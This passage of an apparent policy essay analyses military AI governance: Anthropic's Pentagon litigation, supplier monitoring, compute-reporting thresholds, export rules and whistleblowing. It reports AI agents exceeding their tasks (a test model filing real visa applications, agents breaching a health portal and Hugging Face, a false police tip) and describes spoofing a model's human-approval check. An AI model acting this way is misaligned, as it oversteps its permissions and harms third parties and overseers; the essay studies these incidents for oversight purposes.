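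Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read the word as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She thought the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

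Henderson has the better argument about the statute. A company that writes its restriction into the contract tells the customer exactly what it may not do, which is hard to call sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The majority is right that a model's refusal can endanger soldiers whatever its maker's motives. But every developer trains its models to refuse something, and the department and outside cloud providers test each version of Claude before they approve it for use.

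The two rulings do not formally conflict. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but held that her reading did not control the broader statute. Anthropic therefore won its case in California but remained excluded under the 2018 law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that the department had skipped the required notice, and that the company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. It also cited Hegseth's attacks on the company's "ideology" as evidence of retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels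 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What Anthropic could see

The most important finding in the litigation for arms control is that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the department. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Once the company had supplied a finished model to the department or its main contractor, it could not see the prompts that soldiers typed, change the model or turn it off.

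The army would have broken the contract if it had let Claude select and attack targets on its own, but Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor, a soldier or a journalist.

If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to direct an attack without human approval, that might have helped a little to enforce the restriction. But a model cannot easily tell whether approval is real. An engineer could write software that inserts the words "approved by the duty officer" into every request, and Claude would have no way to check whether such an officer existed.

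Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that did produce some relevant evidence, because it gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. A contract term on evidence could have given the scores to someone outside the unit using the model, such as the department's inspector general, who already investigates misconduct there. A cluster of high scores during an air campaign would then have given an investigator a place to start, and Anthropic would not have had to see the prompts. The scores would still have been of limited use for Rule B, because a request to rank targets may look identical whether or not an officer reviews the answer.

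The appeals ruling makes technical enforcement riskier for a supplier. Anthropic defended itself by showing how little control it had over Claude once the department was using it. A supplier that could monitor every strike and block the unauthorised ones could enforce Rule B much better. But under the majority's reading, it would also be a much clearer supply chain risk, because it could "deny" the product's function. Unless the full court or Congress changes this, American suppliers have a reason to know as little as possible about what the military does with their models.

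Rule A is easier to support by contract. A cloud provider can forbid undeclared training runs above the threshold in its terms. It already knows how many of its chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can notice a likely breach without reading the customer's files. It can also stop the run. A customer could still split the work among several providers, each of which would see only its own share.

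### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

OpenAI published some of its contract's wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's restriction, this limit applies only where the government has already imposed one. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, a directive revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean a human decision before each strike. If the department relaxed the directive, OpenAI's limit would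 also relax, without any change to the contract.

OpenAI's limit is weaker than Anthropic's was, but OpenAI may be better placed to notice a breach if its safeguards work as described. It said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and have security-cleared staff involved. In a memo to his staff, which the press later obtained and the district court quoted, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost a customer, but his doubt is reasonable because outsiders cannot inspect how the safety layer operates on classified work.

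The department's agreements with eight AI companies on 1 May came after Hegseth's instruction, so they should contain an any-lawful-use clause unless somebody made an exception, but outsiders cannot be sure while the full contracts remain secret. Suppliers were in the same position as the developers in the earlier game. Anthropic alone kept its restriction, and a competitor took the work.

Anthropic also stood to lose more than the $200 million agreement. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Lin's injunction limited the damage, but lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors after the appeals ruling to consider dropping Anthropic products entirely, according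 to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Every other supplier could see how heavily the government had, in effect, penalised a company for insisting on a limit.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military customer ended differently, because Microsoft ran the service. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

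Microsoft examined its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These supported parts of the newspaper's report, including details of the ministry's Azure storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft did not open the customer's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of this promise. Microsoft could establish that the unit was storing an unusual amount of data in a particular place, but it needed the press to suggest what the data were.

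An earlier review had no such help. In May 2025 Microsoft reported finding no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. The finding therefore meant little, because Microsoft could not examine much of the relevant evidence.

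Microsoft's withdrawal showed that a supplier can enforce a restriction against an army that depends on its servers. But Microsoft could not stop the surveillance itself, and the army soon looked for a way around the restriction. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

Business records like these would be far more useful for Rule A than for Rule B, because they show how much computing a customer bought but not whether an officer approved a strike.

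### Who should set the limit

The case for leaving military limits to elected governments is strong. Voters can dismiss a government but not Amodei, and legislators and courts can restrain an army. A company might also refuse for bad reasons, such as pressure from a foreign customer. A commander must know before an operation begins whether a weapon will work, but if each supplier added its own restrictions, one operation might depend on a dozen private policies that the suppliers could revise with each new model. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military relies on.

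Arms control is a further reason for this view, because a rival wants a commitment from the state, which only the government can give. Anthropic's restriction would have reassured China only as long as Anthropic kept it, and the company had just rewritten another commitment, its promise to pause development, when circumstances changed.

The first argument for letting suppliers refuse is that they know their own systems. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, and Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding the model's failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. A supplier can warn about such failures without taking over military decisions, just as an engineer can warn that a bridge will not carry tanks. Elections are also a weak check on operations that voters cannot see. Even legislators may learn about a secret use of AI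 long after it has begun, and a supplier may be the only outsider able to object in time. A law written before the technology existed may also permit uses that no legislature considered.

A company's refusal also falls well short of a veto as long as the army can buy elsewhere. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers "to break up with a vendor", because ordinary procurement law lets it leave. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the appeals court, so at least some people with military experience did not regard its position as an intrusion.

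These positions are closer than the court battle suggests, since a government may decline to buy a restricted model and a company may decline to sell an unrestricted one. The serious disagreement is over whether the government may also punish a company for refusing, and the suppliers have the better case. An army that could compel every company to sell on its terms would lose a useful source of honest warnings about unsafe weapons. But a supplier's right to refuse cannot replace Rule B, because an army that wants an autonomous weapon needs only one of several competent suppliers to agree, and if none does, it can use one of the many open-weight models.

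### Limits in law

An any-lawful-use clause makes the law more important. If Congress enacted Rule B, a strike that no human had authorised would be unlawful, so the clause would no longer permit it, and nobody would have to renegotiate a contract. Unlike a supplier's restriction, the law would cover every model the army used, including one that its own engineers had downloaded.

Existing American law is weaker than that. Congress requires the department to notify it of changes to the directive on autonomous weapons and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but neither requirement forbids anything. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. This would be close to making Rule B national law.

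A statute limiting military use does not itself provide evidence of whether the military complies. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the military's own lawyers also make the first judgement of what is lawful, and the supplier may never hear of their decision. Congress can demand records, hold hearings and withhold funding, all in secret session. It is therefore a better enforcer than Anthropic was, provided that legislators want to know whether the military complies. A law that forbids unauthorised strikes should therefore also require the military to record who authorised each strike.

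### Buying the evidence

Procurement officials could write that duty into the contracts. For Rule B, they could require an approval step that operators cannot bypass, a sealed record each time an officer uses it, and notice of every software update that affects it. The main contractor would have to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, including the company that supplied the model, because a change by any of them could disable the step. An inspector general could hold the records so the unit being checked could not edit them.

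Checking every record would be slow, but a sample could reveal a pattern. Suppose an army makes 13,000 strikes, the number of Maven targets in Iran, and 130 of them (1%) are unauthorised. An inspector who investigates 300 strikes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If there were only 13 violations, the chance would fall to about 26%. An inspector can catch an army that routinely ignores Rule B this way, but will usually miss one that breaks it rarely, even though the rule allows no exceptions. The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a violation, but a log showing that someone pressed a button may not reveal one.

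These terms would have drawbacks. A small drone maker may struggle to build sealed logging into its product, and an enemy could learn a lot from a stolen record of approvals. Commanders would also want a way to keep firing if the logging failed. The contract could allow that, but inspectors would then have to examine each failure, since a unit that wanted to avoid being recorded could falsely claim that its equipment had broken.

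For Rule A, a government could buy only from developers that declare their large training runs and let auditors check the records. The risk of losing one contract would be a weak incentive to comply. If a developer had a 20% chance of losing a $200 million contract, its expected loss would be $40 million, much less than the $500 million that cheating earned in the earlier example. Losing every government contract, plus the customers who follow the government's lead, would matter much more. Anthropic's experience suggests that there can be many such customers.

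The government could still waive any of these terms, and its supplier would have every reason to agree.

### Why a contract gives a rival nothing

A contract gives rights to the parties who sign it, and to others only if the parties intend to benefit them. If Palantir promises the US Army that it will record every approval, the army can demand the records. China has no standing to sue for them, will probably never see the contract, and would not learn if the two sides deleted the promise. American officials would be in the same position with a contract between a Chinese supplier and the People's Liberation Army.

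In principle, the army and Palantir could name a joint US-Chinese secretariat in the contract and give it a right to the records. But the parties to a contract can usually amend it together, and the US government could classify the records or forbid Palantir to release them. The secretariat's access would therefore depend on continued US consent, so it would be of little use to China if China suspected the United States of cheating.

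A treaty could solve part of the problem by requiring each government to put certain terms into its military AI contracts and to show inspectors that it had done so. If Palantir then failed to keep the required records, China could hold the United States responsible under the treaty without having to prove anything in an American court. Inspectors would still need access to the records, which is the access that armies are least willing to give.

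Without a treaty, a rival state would be unwise to rely on a supplier's limits on military use, even if the supplier holds firm. On 23 February 2026, a Chinese official could have taken some comfort from the US military's agreement not to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. By the evening of 27 February, the department had rejected that limit and announced Anthropic's exclusion, and OpenAI was taking over the work on other terms. The United States had broken no promise to China and owed it no notice or explanation.

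## Duties to report and to check customers

A law can require every developer, cloud provider and chip maker in a country to report certain activities and identify its customers, whereas contracts bind only the companies that sell to a government. Rule A depends on such laws because a government cannot declare a training run it does not know about.

A reporting law must specify who reports, what triggers a report, what it contains, who receives it, how the recipient protects secrets, and what happens if a report is false. The table gives one possible set of answers for each rule.

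| Part of the duty | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer and every cloud provider it uses | The defence contractor and the army |
| Trigger | A planned training run above the threshold | An update to the approval software, or a strike that nobody authorised |
| Content | Size of the run, sites and dates | Software version, or the time of the strike and the unit involved |
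| Recipient | The national authority | An inspector general outside the unit |
| Protection of secrets | Ranges instead of exact figures, and no model design | No targeting methods |
| After a false report | Fines, loss of chip supplies, prosecution | Loss of contracts, prosecution or court martial |

A reporting duty can fail if its trigger is badly chosen. If developers had to report a training run only when they released the finished model, a rival would get no advance warning and would never learn of models that developers kept for themselves. Rule B is weak in the first row because the army would have to report its own violations.

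Reporting arrangements also differ in who owes the information to whom. A company that shares information voluntarily can stop at any time. Domestic reporting is a legal duty to the company's own government, which can punish it for lying. A treaty declaration is made by a government to the other parties. If OpenAI understated a training run to the US government, it would break American law. If US officials then passed the figure on to China in good faith, the United States would still have made a false declaration.

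### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose Rule A applies to training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful training work, contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. For a site with 100,000 of these chips:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An inspector can count the chips but has to get the 40% utilization figure from the developer's records or estimate it from sensors. If the developer claimed 35%, the same run would come to 8.75 × 10²⁵ operations and would not need to be declared. Governments could avoid disputes over utilization by setting the threshold in chip-hours, at about 70 million for chips of this speed, but an inefficient run would then count the same as an efficient one that performed more operations in the same chip-hours.

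Now suppose the developer spreads the work over five sites with 20,000 chips each. In 29 days each site performs 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. If Rule A applied to each site separately, the developer would not have to declare anything. It could still train much the same model in about the same time, provided the sites could exchange results quickly enough.

Rule A therefore needs an aggregation rule that adds up all the computation used for one model, wherever it happens and whoever owns the chips. The rule should also add up computation over time. Otherwise a developer could stop at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, wait a month and continue under a new project name. A harder case is a developer that uses one model to write the training data for another. Counting the first model's computation would give almost every new model a large total from its predecessors, but excluding it would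 let developers leave some of the computation behind a new model unreported. I expect negotiators to spend longer on this than on the threshold itself.

Only the developer knows for certain that the five sites are working on one model, and it has a reason to hide this. Cloud providers therefore need a lower reporting threshold of their own. If each provider had to report any customer that used more than 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, the reports for all five sites would name the same developer, and the national authority could add up the total. The developer could respond by using eleven sites, each just below 10²⁵. Each site would need only about 9,100 chips, slightly fewer than satellites can reliably detect. But the developer would also need several providers or several false names, which is harder to arrange if providers check who their customers are.

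### American reporting since 2023

The United States briefly had a reporting duty much like this one. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report to the Department of Commerce. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) described these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Until Commerce wrote a more technical definition, the duty applied to most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

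Developers had to report training runs they had planned or begun, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic.

Commerce collected a first round of compulsory answers from major developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports. A covered company with nothing to report would have had to confirm this, according to a summary in the legal database AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Rule A should copy that requirement,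 because a company that stays silent can later claim an oversight, whereas knowingly signing a false confirmation to the federal government is a crime.

The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The order came closer to Rule A than anything Washington has adopted since, although it set no limits and gave foreign governments no right to see the answers.

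Trump's order, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to models instead of notice of training runs. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order forbids using this process to create a licensing requirement.

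The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, which gives companies a reason not to join. They may also question how voluntary the scheme is, because the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

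### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the detailed AI framework was finished, but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House went through it with selected companies the next day and did not plan to publish it.

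Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used the model.

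Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Critics with very different politics also disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only tech companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, objected to leaving the job to the national security agencies.

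There is a reasonable case for classifying the cyber tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. That risk does not justify hiding who the framework covers or what it requires of them.

The framework's main fault for the purposes of Rule A is that it applies too late. Officials told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when the training run that they would have to declare under Rule A is already over. A developer that never meant to release its best model would have no reason to submit it. A rival government would learn nothing from a secret framework and could not tell whether a company had complied with it. The access logs are more promising because they would record who had used a powerful model before the public knew it existed.

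### The October mandate on incidents

The US government took a tougher stance after several AI agents broke into other people's systems. In October, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice version failed to load.

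On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, issued a statement requiring AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. They called this process "not optional" and described it as a national security obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

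Administration officials called the statement a mandate, but it leaves out most of what a reporting law needs. It applies to all AI companies but does not define an incident, list what a report should contain or explain how the government would protect the report. It directs Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, but names no office to receive other companies' reports. It also cites no statute and sets no penalty. The leaders could still cause problems for a company that ignored them, since one of them chairs the Federal Trade Commission and another is Emil Michael of the Department of War.

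The task force held its first formal meeting six days later and assigned Michael to build a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael had written the memorandum that called Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a developer asked to report its own failures to him frankly might reasonably wonder how he would use the information.

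The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that fills some of the gaps. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The guidance also covers near-misses, and asks developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to alter. On 12 November Michael told the task force about progress on national reporting standards, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). At the end of that month, no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

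Companies have been slow to report incidents when they had no duty to do so. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached a government health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay, and could give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents.

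Hoefer also points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Rule A would cause less trouble of this kind, because a developer that declares a large training run admits only to doing something legal, while an incident report may amount to a confession. The developer would mainly worry about revealing commercial secrets, which a government can protect more easily than it can promise immunity.

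Incident reports would be more useful for the US-Chinese incident channel than for Rule A. But the US government could not promptly explain an American AI agent's break-in at a Chinese hospital if the developer took two months to discover it.

### State and European laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all impose reporting duties on developers of powerful models.

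| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation that brings a developer under the law | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties |
| Revenue test | Extra duties above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
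| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Military AI | No general exemption, but gives way to a conflicting federal contract | No general exemption | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both American laws in the table use computation to decide which developers they cover, but neither requires a developer to tell the state before it starts a run of 10²⁶ operations. The European law comes closer to Rule A, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice may be due before training has finished.

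The duties to report incidents are narrower than they look. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American definition of a critical safety incident. In Europe, it is similarly unclear whether OpenAI had to report that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the legal definition depends on harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. OpenAI did report the hack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report inadequate and opened an investigation.

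The American fines are too small to deter a large developer on their own. In the earlier example, a developer gained $500 million by cheating, so a $1 million fine would take away 0.2% of the gain even if inspectors caught every cheat. A European fine could be large enough, since a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million. That would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above about 83%, which few inspectors could promise.

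The military exclusion in the European law would leave a serious gap in an arms control agreement. The law still covers a model that a company sells to both businesses and an army, but a government could commission a separate system for military use only. A rival would worry most about that system, so Rule A would have to cover military training runs explicitly. American states could not close the gap, because they have no power to regulate the federal armed forces. None of the three laws would help much with Rule B, because none requires anyone to report who authorised a strike.

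### Export licences and remote access

Chip makers and cloud providers already have other kinds of duties. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer or country. The United States uses these licences to keep its best AI chips from China, and the applications also create a record of where chips have gone. A national authority enforcing Rule A could compare that record with the number of chips data centres declare.

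For years the controls applied to shipments of physical chips, so a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to restrict this, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

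According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. At 40% use, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The export rule therefore reaches much smaller customers than Rule A would. It also limits how much capacity a customer can have, regardless of what the customer has done with it.

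The rule has its own aggregation clause, which counts data centres as one if their owner has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If five linked sites each gave a Chinese customer 200 chips, the total would be 1,000 and the exporter would need a licence. Rule A could borrow this idea, but it should count sites together if they work on the same model, whether or not they share a network. Otherwise a developer could move its results between sites on physical drives and argue that the sites were not linked.

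The rule can also apply when the chips' use changes later, so a data centre cannot buy them for a Brazilian bank and then quietly rent them to a Chinese developer. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. That threat is probably stronger than a fine, since a cloud provider that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers to competitors that can.

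### Checking customers and locating chips

To obey the November rule, an exporter must know whom a data centre serves, and the data centre must know who owns its customers. Banks have similar duties, known as "know your customer" rules. A cloud provider would confirm a customer's identity, trace its parent company, ask what the computing is for and watch for use that does not match the stated purpose. Under American export law, a seller who is aware that something is highly probable is treated as knowing it, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask.

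In January 2024 Commerce proposed a broader duty, under which American cloud providers would have had to identify all their foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. Rule A would also have to cover domestic customers, because China would mainly want to know about American developers renting American chips, and a check on foreign customers would miss them.

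Governments could also check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key. The check can show that a chip has left the country where its buyer declared it, but not what the chip is computing.

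### What chip makers want

Every licence requirement threatens some of a chip maker's foreign sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the parameters of some models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it but required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

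Nvidia argues that strict export controls help its competitors win foreign markets. The argument has some force for arms control, because American inspectors could get Nvidia's sales records far more easily than Huawei's. If China ran its AI industry entirely on Chinese chips, the United States would lose one of its best ways to check a Chinese declaration. But this only supports selling chips that inspectors can track, and chip makers have not always welcomed tracking.

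In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches or backdoors into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. This is a good objection to a remote off switch, but a much weaker one to a location check, which need not be able to disable anything. Nvidia also had a commercial worry, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier to explain alleged tracking features in a chip it made for China. A chip maker that adds location checks for the US government may lose customers in China, unless both governments have agreed to the checks. Nvidia later developed location software, but installation is optional and smugglers would not install it.

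Nvidia also has an interest in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. Its staff attended the August meetings on the White House framework, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump the week before, Axios reported. Nvidia, a covered company, therefore had access that most of the public and every rival government lacked, though this does not show that it obtained the exemption for open models.

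### From company reports to a treaty declaration

A national authority could combine the reports made under these duties into a declaration that another state could use. Suppose a developer notifies the authority in January that it will train a model in March on 100,000 chips at five sites for 35 days. At 40% utilization, the training run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The cloud providers separately report that the developer has reserved 20,000 chips at each site, and the chip maker's records confirm that each site has at least that many.

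The authority then declares to the treaty's secretariat one run of between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, with its dates and sites. It leaves out the model's design and the exact total, much as Britain leaves out a chemical plant's precise output. When training ends, the providers report how much computing the developer used. If their figures add up to 1.8 × 10²⁶, the authority can ask the developer about the difference before a foreign inspector does.

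This system can catch a company that lies to its government, because the company would escape detection only if the developer, cloud providers and chip maker all gave matching false figures. It is much less useful against a government that lies to its rival, because the national authority chooses what to pass on and could leave out a run that the army had ordered. The secretariat would therefore need some records that come straight from the machines.

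The United States could build its authority from an existing agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues chip export licences and ran the 2024 survey of AI developers. The bureau also collects American chemical companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so some of its staff already know how to turn a company's paperwork into a treaty document.

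The OPCW could not receive the AI declarations. Its powers cover toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, and its members are states, so it cannot give orders even to a chemical company. The convention forbids helping anyone to make chemical weapons, and members must make this a crime. A person who used an AI model to design a nerve agent for an attack could go to prison under national law, but the model's developer would not have to declare anything to the OPCW. Members would have to amend the convention to give the OPCW power over training runs, and a single negative vote at the amendment conference would block the change, so a new treaty would probably be easier.

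### Employees who report

Company reports are least reliable when managers have decided to cheat, and employees may then be the only people who can correct them. Suppose each employee who knows about a hidden training run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

where n is the number who know. With 300 people, p is about 95%, but with 20 it is only 18%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, then p for the group of 20 would rise to 64%. Real colleagues influence one another, and managers would choose the most loyal ones, so these figures are optimistic. Still, protection matters most for small, secretive teams.

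California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. This protection is too narrow for Rule A, because a hidden training run may pose no immediate danger, and the person who notices it may be a technician at a cloud provider who sees 20,000 chips running at full power for a customer that supposedly hosts websites. A law supporting Rule A should protect anyone who reports an undeclared run, regardless of their job, even if the model is harmless.

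Employees can have financial reasons to stay silent even when the law protects them. An engineer who owns shares in the company could lose a lot of money if their report led a government to cut off the company's chip supply. The US Securities and Exchange Commission deals with a similar problem by paying informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same scheme could work for false declarations, provided the penalties were much larger than California's.

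Protection under national law fails when the government itself is breaking the treaty. An American engineer who learned that the army had ordered a secret run would gain little by telling the national authority, and might be prosecuted for telling a joint US-Chinese secretariat. A Chinese engineer would probably face worse. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear reactor, described the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could oblige each state to let its citizens speak to inspectors, but a government that was already breaking the treaty would have little reason to honour that clause.

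For Rule B, people inside the armed forces matter more than company employees. A drone operator may know that an officer approves every target without looking at the screen, but the contractor cannot see this and the log will not record it. American law protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, and gives similar protection to many contractors' employees. It does not protect either group if they take classified evidence to a foreign inspector.

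## Shared standards and independent auditors

The national authority in that last example could add up figures from a developer, its cloud providers and a chip maker only if they all measured computation in the same way. A shared standard is an agreed way to measure, record or test something. It differs from a legal limit, which forbids something, and from a company's promise, which the company can take back. Under Rule A, the limit would be 10²⁶ operations, and the standard would be the method of counting them. A developer that announced it would use this method, when no law required it to, would be making a promise.

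Governments can agree on standards before they agree on limits. American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests, five years before their governments banned most of them. Their work gave the negotiators a common technical starting point, though it didn't settle how many inspections to allow.

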